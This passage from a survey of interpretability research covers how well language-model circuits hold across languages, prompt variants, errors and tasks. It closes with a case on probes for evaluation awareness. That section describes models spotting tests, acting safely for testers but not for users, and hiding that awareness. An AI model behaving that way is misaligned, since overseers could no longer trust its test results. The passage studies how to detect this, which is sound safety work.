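The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote them after reading passages in which each signal was strong. Franco and colleagues then tested whether each description picked out such passages better than random ones, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. They call the interpretations suggestive. They also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the clusters don't cover its mistakes.

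### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis with IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. As earlier research had found, the model used many of the same components in every language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Some signals are therefore common to all four languages and others are specific to one.

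A model can use language-specific signals and still follow the same procedure across languages. For example, a head might look for a repeated name in every language but receive that information through signals tied to particular words. To find out which differences matter, researchers would need to swap signals between languages and check whether the answer stays the same.

Circuits were more alike in more closely related languages. The distance between circuits correlated 0.83 with a measure of how much the languages differ in syntax and 0.88 with a measure of how distantly they are related. But four languages make only six pairs. Three of those pairs include English, and the other three are between languages descended from Latin, so most of the correlation could come from the difference between English and the rest. Spanish and Portuguese also have many similar words, which could make their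 circuits more alike even if the model handles their grammar differently. Franco and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B, but they describe this part of their study as suggestive.

### Running a circuit on another variant

Circuits can differ in structure and still do the same job, as the study of rare and common words showed, so a more direct test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and run it on another. Rai and colleagues did this with 32 variants of four tasks in three models. They found each circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others.

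A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. To set that floor, the researchers repeatedly drew two random resamples of the test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and took the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores. The median floor was 0.056 on the faithfulness scale.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
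|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most pairs transferred in only one direction. One mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but one for sums of two did not work on sums of three. Researchers who test only one direction could easily mistake one-way transfer for full generalization or complete failure.

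A circuit's faithfulness can depend on where the relevant fact appears in the prompt. In one set of prompts, eight objects are in eight boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. The task is the same for every box, and only the answer's position in the list changes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

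The overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55), though it was lower for pairs that transferred neither way (0.45).

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants had circuits that transferred both ways, even though Nainani and colleagues found that the model reused all 26 heads in their variants. Both results can be true because the studies used partly different variants, and because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. A claim that a circuit generalizes is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the heads, the connections or the behaviour of the isolated circuit carried over.

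Researchers may not know in advance which differences between prompts matter. Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which estimates how much each connection contributes to the model's output on each prompt, groups prompts with similar profiles, and finds a circuit for each group. They tried it on mixtures of the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the box prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method seems able to find large differences that nobody anticipated, but a failure to find any is weak evidence that a task has one mechanism.

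### Does a stable circuit predict good performance?

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes judging a model by how much its circuit changes across versions of a task. Sun's reasoning is that a model that has learned a general method should use it on every version. For each version, Sun ranks all the model's connections by how much ablating each one changes the model's performance. The circuit's stability is the average correlation between these rankings.

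In one case study, Gemma-2-2b added numbers of one to eight digits, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. The circuits fell into about five groups, although the number depends on the correlation threshold for a match. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number. Accuracy differed too, at 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when the two-digit number came first. A model that ignored the order of the numbers would have been equally accurate on both.

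Researchers have to decide when a circuit should stay the same before they measure its stability, because stability is not always desirable. Adding parentheses to a logical expression that contains only "not" never changes its value, so the circuit should stay the same. In the small model phi-1.5, the circuit changed and performance fell by 40%. In an expression with both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the value, so a good model may need to process the two versions differently.

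The evidence that stability predicts generalization is correlational and comes from three case studies, and the direction of cause is unclear. When a model gets most sums of a certain length wrong, an ablation has little correct behaviour to disrupt, so low accuracy could make the ranking of connections unstable. In the third case study, prompting two larger models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy on sports questions and their circuits' stability. However, Sun compared random fifths of the same dataset in that study, which tests reliability more than generalization. A more convincing study would measure stability first, then use it to predict accuracy on versions of the task not yet tried.

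### Testing the circuit on the model's mistakes

An explanation of how a model chooses between two names should also explain why it sometimes chooses the wrong one, so the model's errors are another way to test a circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of the 100,000 IOI test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts without explaining any of the model's errors.

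The study measured how often each circuit agreed with the model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. With the rest of the model set to average activations, the circuit from Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Three circuits from automatic methods reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors, although those methods were meant to match all of the model's predictions, including its mistakes.

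Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half the errors. The original circuit reproduces far fewer because it usually gives the right answer where the model does not. It also outperforms the model it is meant to explain on the DoubleIO prompts.

Errors might be hard to reproduce just because the model chose them by a narrow margin. The researchers checked this by comparing errors with correct answers chosen by similar margins. On IOI, the original circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. On some multiple-choice science questions, most of the gap disappeared. A circuit with 2% of Llama's connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors and 46.7% of the close correct answers, so it had trouble with close decisions in general.

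When the weight on errors in the search was increased to half of the total weight, a circuit from the program ACDC reproduced 37.0% of IOI errors instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding heads to the original circuit worked better. The researchers searched for additions that would reproduce the model's errors and selected 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29% of the errors. Because errors are so rare, the small drop in agreement on correct answers still offsets most of the gain. The larger circuit matched the model on 137 more errors but on 106 fewer correct answers.

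The added heads carry information about the object being given, which the original circuit leaves out. One of the model's errors was to complete "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from "bone" with what they would have taken from "snack". This kind of replacement restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. In 68 of those 107 cases, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, so a large part of the object's influence passes through those heads.

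An object should not affect who receives it. The original circuit could not include the object's influence because researchers had averaged the activations at the object's position over prompts with many different objects. The extended circuit shows that these errors come partly from outside the 26 heads at their published positions, but it does not explain why "bone" causes errors.

### What counts as an error

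In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report far more errors. GPT-2 small's accuracy on their 300 IOI prompts was 79.7%. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but that earlier study found that the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

The difference comes largely from the scoring. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate three tokens and counted the answer as correct only if the first word was the right name. A model that continues "John gave the keys to" with "the" fails this test even if it gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compares only the two names, so it could count the same case as correct.

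| Prompts | What the model has to do | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, prompts used to select the added heads | Prefer the right name to the other one | 463 of 42,584 (1.1%) |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi, all prompts | Produce the right name as the next word | 61 of 300 (20.3%) |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi, prompts without "the keys" | Produce the right name as the next word | 19 of 255 (7.5%) |

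The object explains most of the remaining difference. When the object was "the keys", GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts. Without those prompts, its error rate is close to the 8% that *MIB* found when the model could produce any token. In each of five runs with different random prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the word "keys" was activating a concept of cryptographic keys, which interfered with the choice of name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features that are mostly inactive on any one text. One feature, which an automatic labelling system had associated with encryption, was about 56 times stronger on failed prompts. But when they removed it, accuracy on "the keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was also the strongest correlate of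 failure in only one of the five runs.

A simpler explanation is that the model may have predicted "the" without confusing the two people, because "the keys to" is often followed by a phrase such as "the house" or "the car". Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report which wrong words the model produced, so their results don't show whether this happened. Counting wrong names separately from other wrong words would be an easy check.

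The IOI circuit was only meant to explain the choice between two names. If the model's errors are mostly words like "the" rather than names, the circuit could be correct without explaining those errors. Researchers who test a circuit on errors should therefore use the same scoring rule they used to find it, or say they are testing a broader claim.

### Building a set of format variants

Some changes of wording test a claim much better than others. The table shows four possible endings for "When John and Mary went to the store," and the answer each of three rules would give. The expected answer is "Mary" for all four endings.

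| Ending | The name that isn't the subject | The name that occurs once | The recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| "Mary was happy. John gave a drink to" | Mary | None | Mary |
| "John was given a drink by" | Mary | Mary | John |
| "he gave a drink to" | Mary | John or Mary | Mary |

Rai and colleagues included a passive variant like the third ending. It makes John the recipient, so the model has to name the giver, but they described it as keeping the roles of giver and recipient. GPT-2 small got 94.8% of these prompts right, but it could have done so by choosing the name that occurs once. The second and fourth endings are better tests of that rule, although the fourth also requires the model to match "he" to the right name.

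The studies in this section suggest the following procedure:

1. **Write down the rival rules first.** Include variants on which they give different answers. A hundred new names and places are of little use if every rule still predicts "Mary".
2. **Change one thing at a time.** Rai and colleagues varied complexity, syntax and subject matter separately, and compared only variants that differed in one of them. If a new prompt has both a third person and a passive verb, nobody can tell which one broke the circuit.
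3. **Include changes that should matter.** A circuit that behaves the same on every prompt may have missed something. An extra mention of John is a useful control for an extra mention of Mary, and parentheses should affect some logical expressions but not others.
4. **Vary the incidental words and report results for each.** An average over eight objects hid the fact that GPT-2 small almost always failed on one of them.
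5. **Decide how the circuit applies to new positions.** If a variant adds a second "Mary", the duplicate token heads should be able to respond to it. Ablating them there while they still run at the second "John" gives away the answer. The corrupted prompts should follow the same rule in every variant, so that a change in the circuit does not come from a change in the comparison.
6. **Check the full model on every variant.** Rai and colleagues left out addition for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved only 28.6% of the two-number sums. They also dropped a pair of box variants because, on one of them, the fully ablated model scored almost as well as the intact one, which made faithfulness meaningless.
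7. **Set a noise floor, then test transfer in both directions.** Use prompts that played no part in finding either circuit, and compare the circuits' structure only afterwards.
8. **Report right and wrong answers separately, with the number of each.** Rare errors require a large set of prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* leaves out two *MIB* tasks because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other, too few for a useful estimate.

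## Comparing circuits across tasks and discovery methods

Even if a circuit reappears in repeated searches and works on new wordings, it may still consist of components the model needs for everything it does, just as people need sight for the Stroop task and most other tasks. To rule this out, researchers have to ablate the circuit and measure performance on other tasks too. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage, have long relied on this kind of comparison.

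### Single and double dissociations

Brain damage left a patient known as D.F. unable to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but still able to push the card through the slot as if posting a letter. This is a single dissociation, because the damage disrupted one task and spared another. It suggests that judging an angle and guiding the hand are separate abilities. But if judging the angle is harder, mild damage to something both tasks need could produce the same result.

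A double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, adds a case with the opposite pattern. Some people with damage in a different part of the brain can judge the angle of a slot but turn their hand the wrong way when they reach for it. Difficulty alone cannot explain both cases, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that the brain has a separate module for each ability. Researchers have produced double dissociations by damaging simulated networks that had no separate modules. With enough patients, a few will show each pattern by chance, and those cases attract the most attention. The two tasks may also differ in several ways besides the abilities they are named after. The absence of a dissociation is also hard to interpret, because a stroke can damage neighbouring regions that do unrelated work.

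Circuit studies avoid some of these problems. Researchers can choose what to damage, start from the same intact model each time, and compare the result with the damage from a random set of components. With two tasks and a circuit for each, they might find any of these patterns:

| Ablate circuit A, measure task A | Ablate circuit A, measure task B | Ablate circuit B, measure task A | Ablate circuit B, measure task B | Possible explanation |
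|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Small drop | Not tested | Not tested | Task A depends more on circuit A, or is easier to disrupt |
| Large drop | Small drop | Small drop | Large drop | Each circuit matters more to its own task |
| Large drop | Large drop | Small drop | Large drop | Task B needs circuit A as well as something of its own |
| Large drop | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop | The tasks share a procedure, or both circuits contain parts that every task needs |

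A study that fills in only the first column cannot distinguish between these patterns. Hanna and colleagues make this criticism of Zhang and colleagues, who set some of a model's parameters to zero, saw its performance fall in several languages, and called those parameters a core linguistic region without checking whether the damage was limited to language.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani filled in the whole table for six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, the multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

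Patching each component separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects with attribution patching:

$$\text{effect}_c \approx \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are a component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the log-probability of the right answer. The last term is the gradient, which measures how much $L$ would change if the activation changed slightly. The study uses two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Because a gradient at a single point can be misleading, EAP-IG averages it over five points between the two prompts. RelP calculates the gradient with modified rules.

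The researchers applied both methods to whole components and to neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 components but at least 229,000 neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the top 10% of components or neurons formed that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S_P$, contained everything that appeared in at least a fraction $P$ of these circuits, with $P$ set to one half in the main analysis.

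The first measure is how much of a typical example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

"Reuse" here refers to different examples of one task. Other researchers use the word for components that recur across tasks.

The second measure is the specificity gap. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit, the gap for task A is

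$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the Addition circuit lowers performance on Addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. A gap of zero means that ablating the other tasks' circuits does just as much damage on average.

The study also measured necessity. It took the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, subtracted the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size, and divided the difference by the intact model's accuracy.

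| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The component circuits were very consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to that task. The two results are connected, since a circuit made of parts that every prompt needs will recur on every example, and ablating it will damage every task. The neuron circuits were specific, but most of the neurons that mattered for one example of a task did not matter for most other examples.

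The size of the circuits partly explains the component result. Each circuit contains a tenth of the components in Gemma 2 2B, or about 24. EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks in this model, which has 26 of them, and any two circuits of 24 MLP blocks would share at least 22. Ablating either circuit removes nearly every MLP block, so the model would be unlikely to still perform any task. Too few MLP blocks also remain outside the circuit to form a properly matched random set.

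But the gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where at least half of each circuit consisted of attention heads. With RelP, the gap was about 13 points in both Gemma models and about zero in the other three models. The results also don't depend on replacing activations with zeros. When Li and Subramani replaced them with averages, the EAP-IG gap was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

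### Exceptions and shared parts

The researchers split each pair of component circuits into the components they shared and those exclusive to one circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except Addition. Ablating the components exclusive to Addition removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged other tasks at least about as much as their own.

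IOI was the exception at the neuron level, where ablating the task's own circuit left accuracy unchanged. A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features and found 256 that appeared in the circuits of at least half the IOI examples. With these ablated, the model still chose the right name every time. But ablating each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the common features encode the prompt template, while the features that select the recipient differ between examples. If so, looking for features that all the examples share is likely to miss the ones that select the recipient.

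The other feature results resembled those for neurons. The average gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, while components had at least 91% reuse on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from Addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, so they may be easier to study, but they did not combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons.

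In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Heads often do this when they have nothing useful to attend to. Another, head 18 in layer 15, directed 34% of its attention to the digits in Addition, 47% to "true" and "false" in the logic task, and 47% to the names in IOI. A researcher who had only the IOI prompts might reasonably have called it a name head. The attention percentages come from 16 prompts per task and don't show what the heads do with the information.

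### A matrix of tasks and methods

Using two discovery methods on six tasks also lets researchers apply Campbell and Fiske's matrix to circuits, with tasks replacing traits and circuit overlap replacing correlations.

| Requirement | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods should agree substantially on the same task | Overlap of 0.23 | Overlap of 0.16 |
| They should agree more than one method does on two different tasks | No: 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP | Yes, narrowly: the average is at most 0.12 |
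| They should agree more than two methods do on two different tasks | Not measured | Not measured |
| The same tasks should resemble each other with either method | Partly: the two ARC circuits are very similar with both | Partly: the same pair stands out |

The component circuits clearly fail the second requirement. An EAP-IG circuit for IOI predicts the components of EAP-IG circuits for other tasks better than those of IOI circuits found by other methods. The schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty had the same problem. A list of components from one method therefore shouldn't be named after the task alone.

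Overlap depends on the circuits' sizes and the kinds of component they contain, so it can't be interpreted like a correlation. Two random tenths of a model would overlap by about 0.05, so 0.23 is better than chance, though part of the agreement may arise because both methods select a disproportionate number of MLP blocks. The Gemma models also raise the between-task figure of 0.56. In the Llama models, the average sizes of the shared parts imply an overlap between tasks of roughly 0.35 to 0.4 with EAP-IG. In these models the two methods overlapped by 0.15 to 0.45 on the same task, so it is less clear that circuits overlap more across tasks than across methods.

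The methods also differ in what they estimate. In this study, RelP approximated the effect of putting clean activations into the corrupted run, while EAP-IG averaged over points between the two runs. Patching in opposite directions can identify different components even when both results are correct, so the disagreement does not establish which method is better. The matrix shows only that these lists of components are poor evidence of a mechanism that belongs to one task. The tasks may still have mechanisms of their own, because the same head can carry different information in each task.

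### When shared components mean a shared algorithm

The more optimistic explanation of the overlap is that the tasks share a procedure. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, then asks for the textbook's colour. In GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits are the same. In both tasks, some heads detect repetition, and that signal determines which word other heads copy to the output.

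The inhibition heads, which turn attention away from the wrong name in IOI, were also active in Colored Objects, but they received misleading signals and did not help the model find the colour. Merullo and colleagues therefore intervened to make these heads behave more as they do in IOI. Accuracy rose sharply, and the later heads changed their behaviour as expected. This is much stronger evidence than the 78% overlap. If the heads mattered only because every task needs them, we would have little reason to expect this intervention to improve the answers about colours.

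Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks that are related by design. They trained a 58-million-parameter model to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating or reversing them. They then found a circuit for each operation and ran it on the others. The table shows how often each circuit produced exactly the right output.

| Circuit | Copy | Repeat | Echo (copy, then repeat the last symbol) | Reverse |
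|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Repeat | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Echo | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Reverse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The circuits for repeating and echoing can also copy, which makes sense because both operations begin by copying the string. The copy circuit cannot repeat, although copying twice would give the right answer, so it presumably lacks whatever starts the second copy. The reverse circuit cannot do any of the other three operations. This pattern is good evidence that some of the circuits share a function. But the model learned only string operations, so the experiment does not show how much these circuits would have in common with those for an unrelated task.

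The result also depends on the score used. When Mondorf and colleagues averaged over all output positions, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.74 on echo, but it never produced a whole echo correctly. Copy and echo have the same output until the final symbol, where the circuit's faithfulness was 0.47.

Li and Subramani object that earlier work on shared circuits did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. In their study, the circuits for Addition and the ARC questions also overlapped, though those tasks have no obvious algorithm in common. They also suggest that reuse could be a strength. Training may produce general operations, such as retrieving an item from the text, that help a model with new problems. Researchers would then have reason to study the shared components for their own sake, but they would still need to label each component by its operation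 rather than by the task used to find it.

### Formal and functional language skills

Psychologists addressed task impurity by using several varied tasks for each ability. Hanna and colleagues came close to this design with five tasks that test the form of language and five that test its use. The formal tasks include making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks include IOI, Colored Objects, remembering which object is in which box, and naming a country's capital. Separate brain networks seem to support these two kinds of skill in people, although neuroscientists still debate this.

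The researchers looked for the same division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They then measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared and how well each circuit performed the other's task, which they call cross-task faithfulness.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
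| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap provides little evidence of a formal network, because two formal circuits share only slightly more connections than a formal circuit and a functional circuit do. When the researchers grouped the tasks by similarity of overlap, the formal and functional tasks were mixed, but the formal tasks formed their own group when the researchers used cross-task faithfulness instead. This grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons.

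Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits might share the few connections that most affect performance and differ in dozens that hardly affect it. Cross-task faithfulness would then be high and overlap low. Differences in size also limit overlap. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average and the one for Colored Objects contained 3.00%, so their overlap could hardly exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. For these reasons, Hanna and colleagues regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity. However, as with ordinary faithfulness, leaving out parts that work against the right answer can inflate it.

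The evidence for a separate formal network is still modest. A faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. This is higher than 0.01, but far too low for the circuits to be interchangeable.

Hanna and colleagues also found that every MLP block in the model belonged to every circuit. To test whether the circuits for functional tasks overlapped with those for formal tasks only because the prompts were in English, they added simple arithmetic in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these added tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. Removing the parts common to all circuits at least halved the size of each circuit but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

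Their component circuits had low overlap, unlike those in the six-task study. This is most likely because these circuits were larger. A typical one contained a quarter of the model, so the MLP blocks were only a small part of it. In a circuit that contains a tenth of a smaller model, the MLP blocks can be most of the components being compared.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The largest study of this kind is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). It covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to rank MLP neurons by how much they supported the right answer, then selected the top 0.1% (1,311 to 2,523 neurons).

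Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains. The researchers then ablated each task's neurons and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
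|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

This amounts to a set of double dissociations, since damage to each domain mostly spares the other three, though the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The sizes of the drops also depend on the ablation method. Han and colleagues replaced activations with those from a version of the problem that had a different answer, which pushed the model towards a mistake. When they used average activations instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within the formal domain shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within the physical domain from 14.9 to 1.8. Damage was still greater within domains than between them.

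Tasks in a domain often have similar prompts, so the neurons might respond to the subject matter or format instead of the reasoning. Han and colleagues found that similarity between the prompts' meanings did not reproduce the domains as well as the neurons did. After they controlled for such similarity, sharing a domain still predicted greater overlap between two tasks, although the effect was much weaker with the control based on whole sentences (0.14) than with the three based on words (0.38 to 0.47).

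Their second reply is that the same analysis of GPT-2 small separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. GPT-2 small cannot do the reasoning tasks, so they conclude that the divisions do not come from the datasets. This control is less convincing because GPT-2 small usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem, so it hardly responded to the difference that the method relies on. A larger model might also have neurons for a particular format that GPT-2 small lacks.

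Prompt format could affect the results of this study, because seven of the nine physical tasks use one template with two solved examples, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Answer type could also matter. The researchers measured neurons only at the last token before the answer, where some neurons may simply make a type of answer more likely, such as a number or an emotion. All nine arithmetic tasks have numerical answers, and several social tasks have emotions as answers. The similarity controls compared only the prompts, so they do not rule out an effect of answer type.

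### Why the findings on specificity differ

Most of the apparent conflict between the 46-task study and the finding that circuits are not specific disappears when the same kinds of unit are compared. Han and colleagues studied neurons, and Li and Subramani also found that neuron circuits were specific. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons. If Addition and IOI use different neurons in one block, their circuits will be separate at the neuron level but will share the block at the component level, and removing the block will damage both tasks.

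How specific a circuit appears also depends on the cutoff for including components. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Ablating that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. In the six-task study, the EAP-IG gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points as the circuits grew from the top 10% to the top 30%. Researchers who claim that a circuit is specific therefore need to state how much of the model it includes.

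The two studies also measure different things. The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with other tasks' circuits. The 46-task study tests whether the damage from disrupting a task's neurons spreads to related tasks, and leaves out the effect on the task itself. It could therefore find a mechanism for a whole domain, which the smaller study was not designed to do. But even within a domain, two tasks shared only about an eighth of their neurons, so "the neurons for physical reasoning" would be misleading.

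Neither result shows that a model relies on the same neurons for every example of a task. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's effects over all the examples, so a neuron could make the list by mattering greatly on some and not at all on others. The low reuse in the smaller study suggests that this may be common. Models with 24 billion parameters or more may also be better organised than those with 4 billion or fewer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

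These two studies use "neuron" to mean a unit inside an MLP block, but Hanna and colleagues use it for one number in the output of any component, including an attention head. The 46-task study did not examine attention heads, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a circuit of heads, like the one for IOI, is specific.

### Crossing abilities with formats

A better test would vary the ability and the format separately. In the six-task study, RelP circuits for the colour question overlapped with those for the two ARC tasks by 0.46 to 0.86. Finding a colour in a sentence has little in common with answering a science question, but all three tasks are multiple-choice. They also all used corrupted prompts from *MIB* that rearrange the options, which favours the components that report an answer.

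For the ability to identify a recipient, researchers could start with four tasks:

| | Complete the sentence | Choose option A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the object? | "John gave a drink to" | "Who received the drink?" |
| What colour is the object? | "The colour of the box is" | "What colour is the box?" |

Ablating the circuit found for the first recipient task should damage the other recipient task more than the colour task in the same format if the circuit belongs to the ability, and less if it belongs to the format. The 46-task study partly addresses this question with its arithmetic tasks, most of which appear in both symbols and words. These tasks drew on many of the same neurons, but their answers are numbers in both cases. For the recipient tasks, researchers would also need to vary whether the answer is a name or a letter, and repeat the comparison with a second discovery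 method.

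## A worked case: does a probe detect evaluation awareness or the format of a benchmark?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested rather than used normally (in deployment). It matters for safety because a model that recognised tests could refuse dangerous requests from testers and comply with the same requests from users, which would make its test results poor evidence of how it behaves in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often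 on being in a test.

In both cases, the evidence came from what the model wrote. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, calls this "verbalized" evaluation awareness and expects more capable models to conceal it better. A probe might detect awareness that a model does not mention. To train one, researchers usually use benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and messages to a chatbot as examples of deployment. These prompts differ in format as well as context, so a probe that distinguishes them may have learned either difference.

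### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format separately, which produced four groups of prompts:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and arithmetic | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations |

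The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the users' messages 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of user messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable user messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems, with instructions not to mention a test. Some rewrites already included an answer. With these answers present, the probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%, so this small flaw in the prompts had hidden much of the effect.

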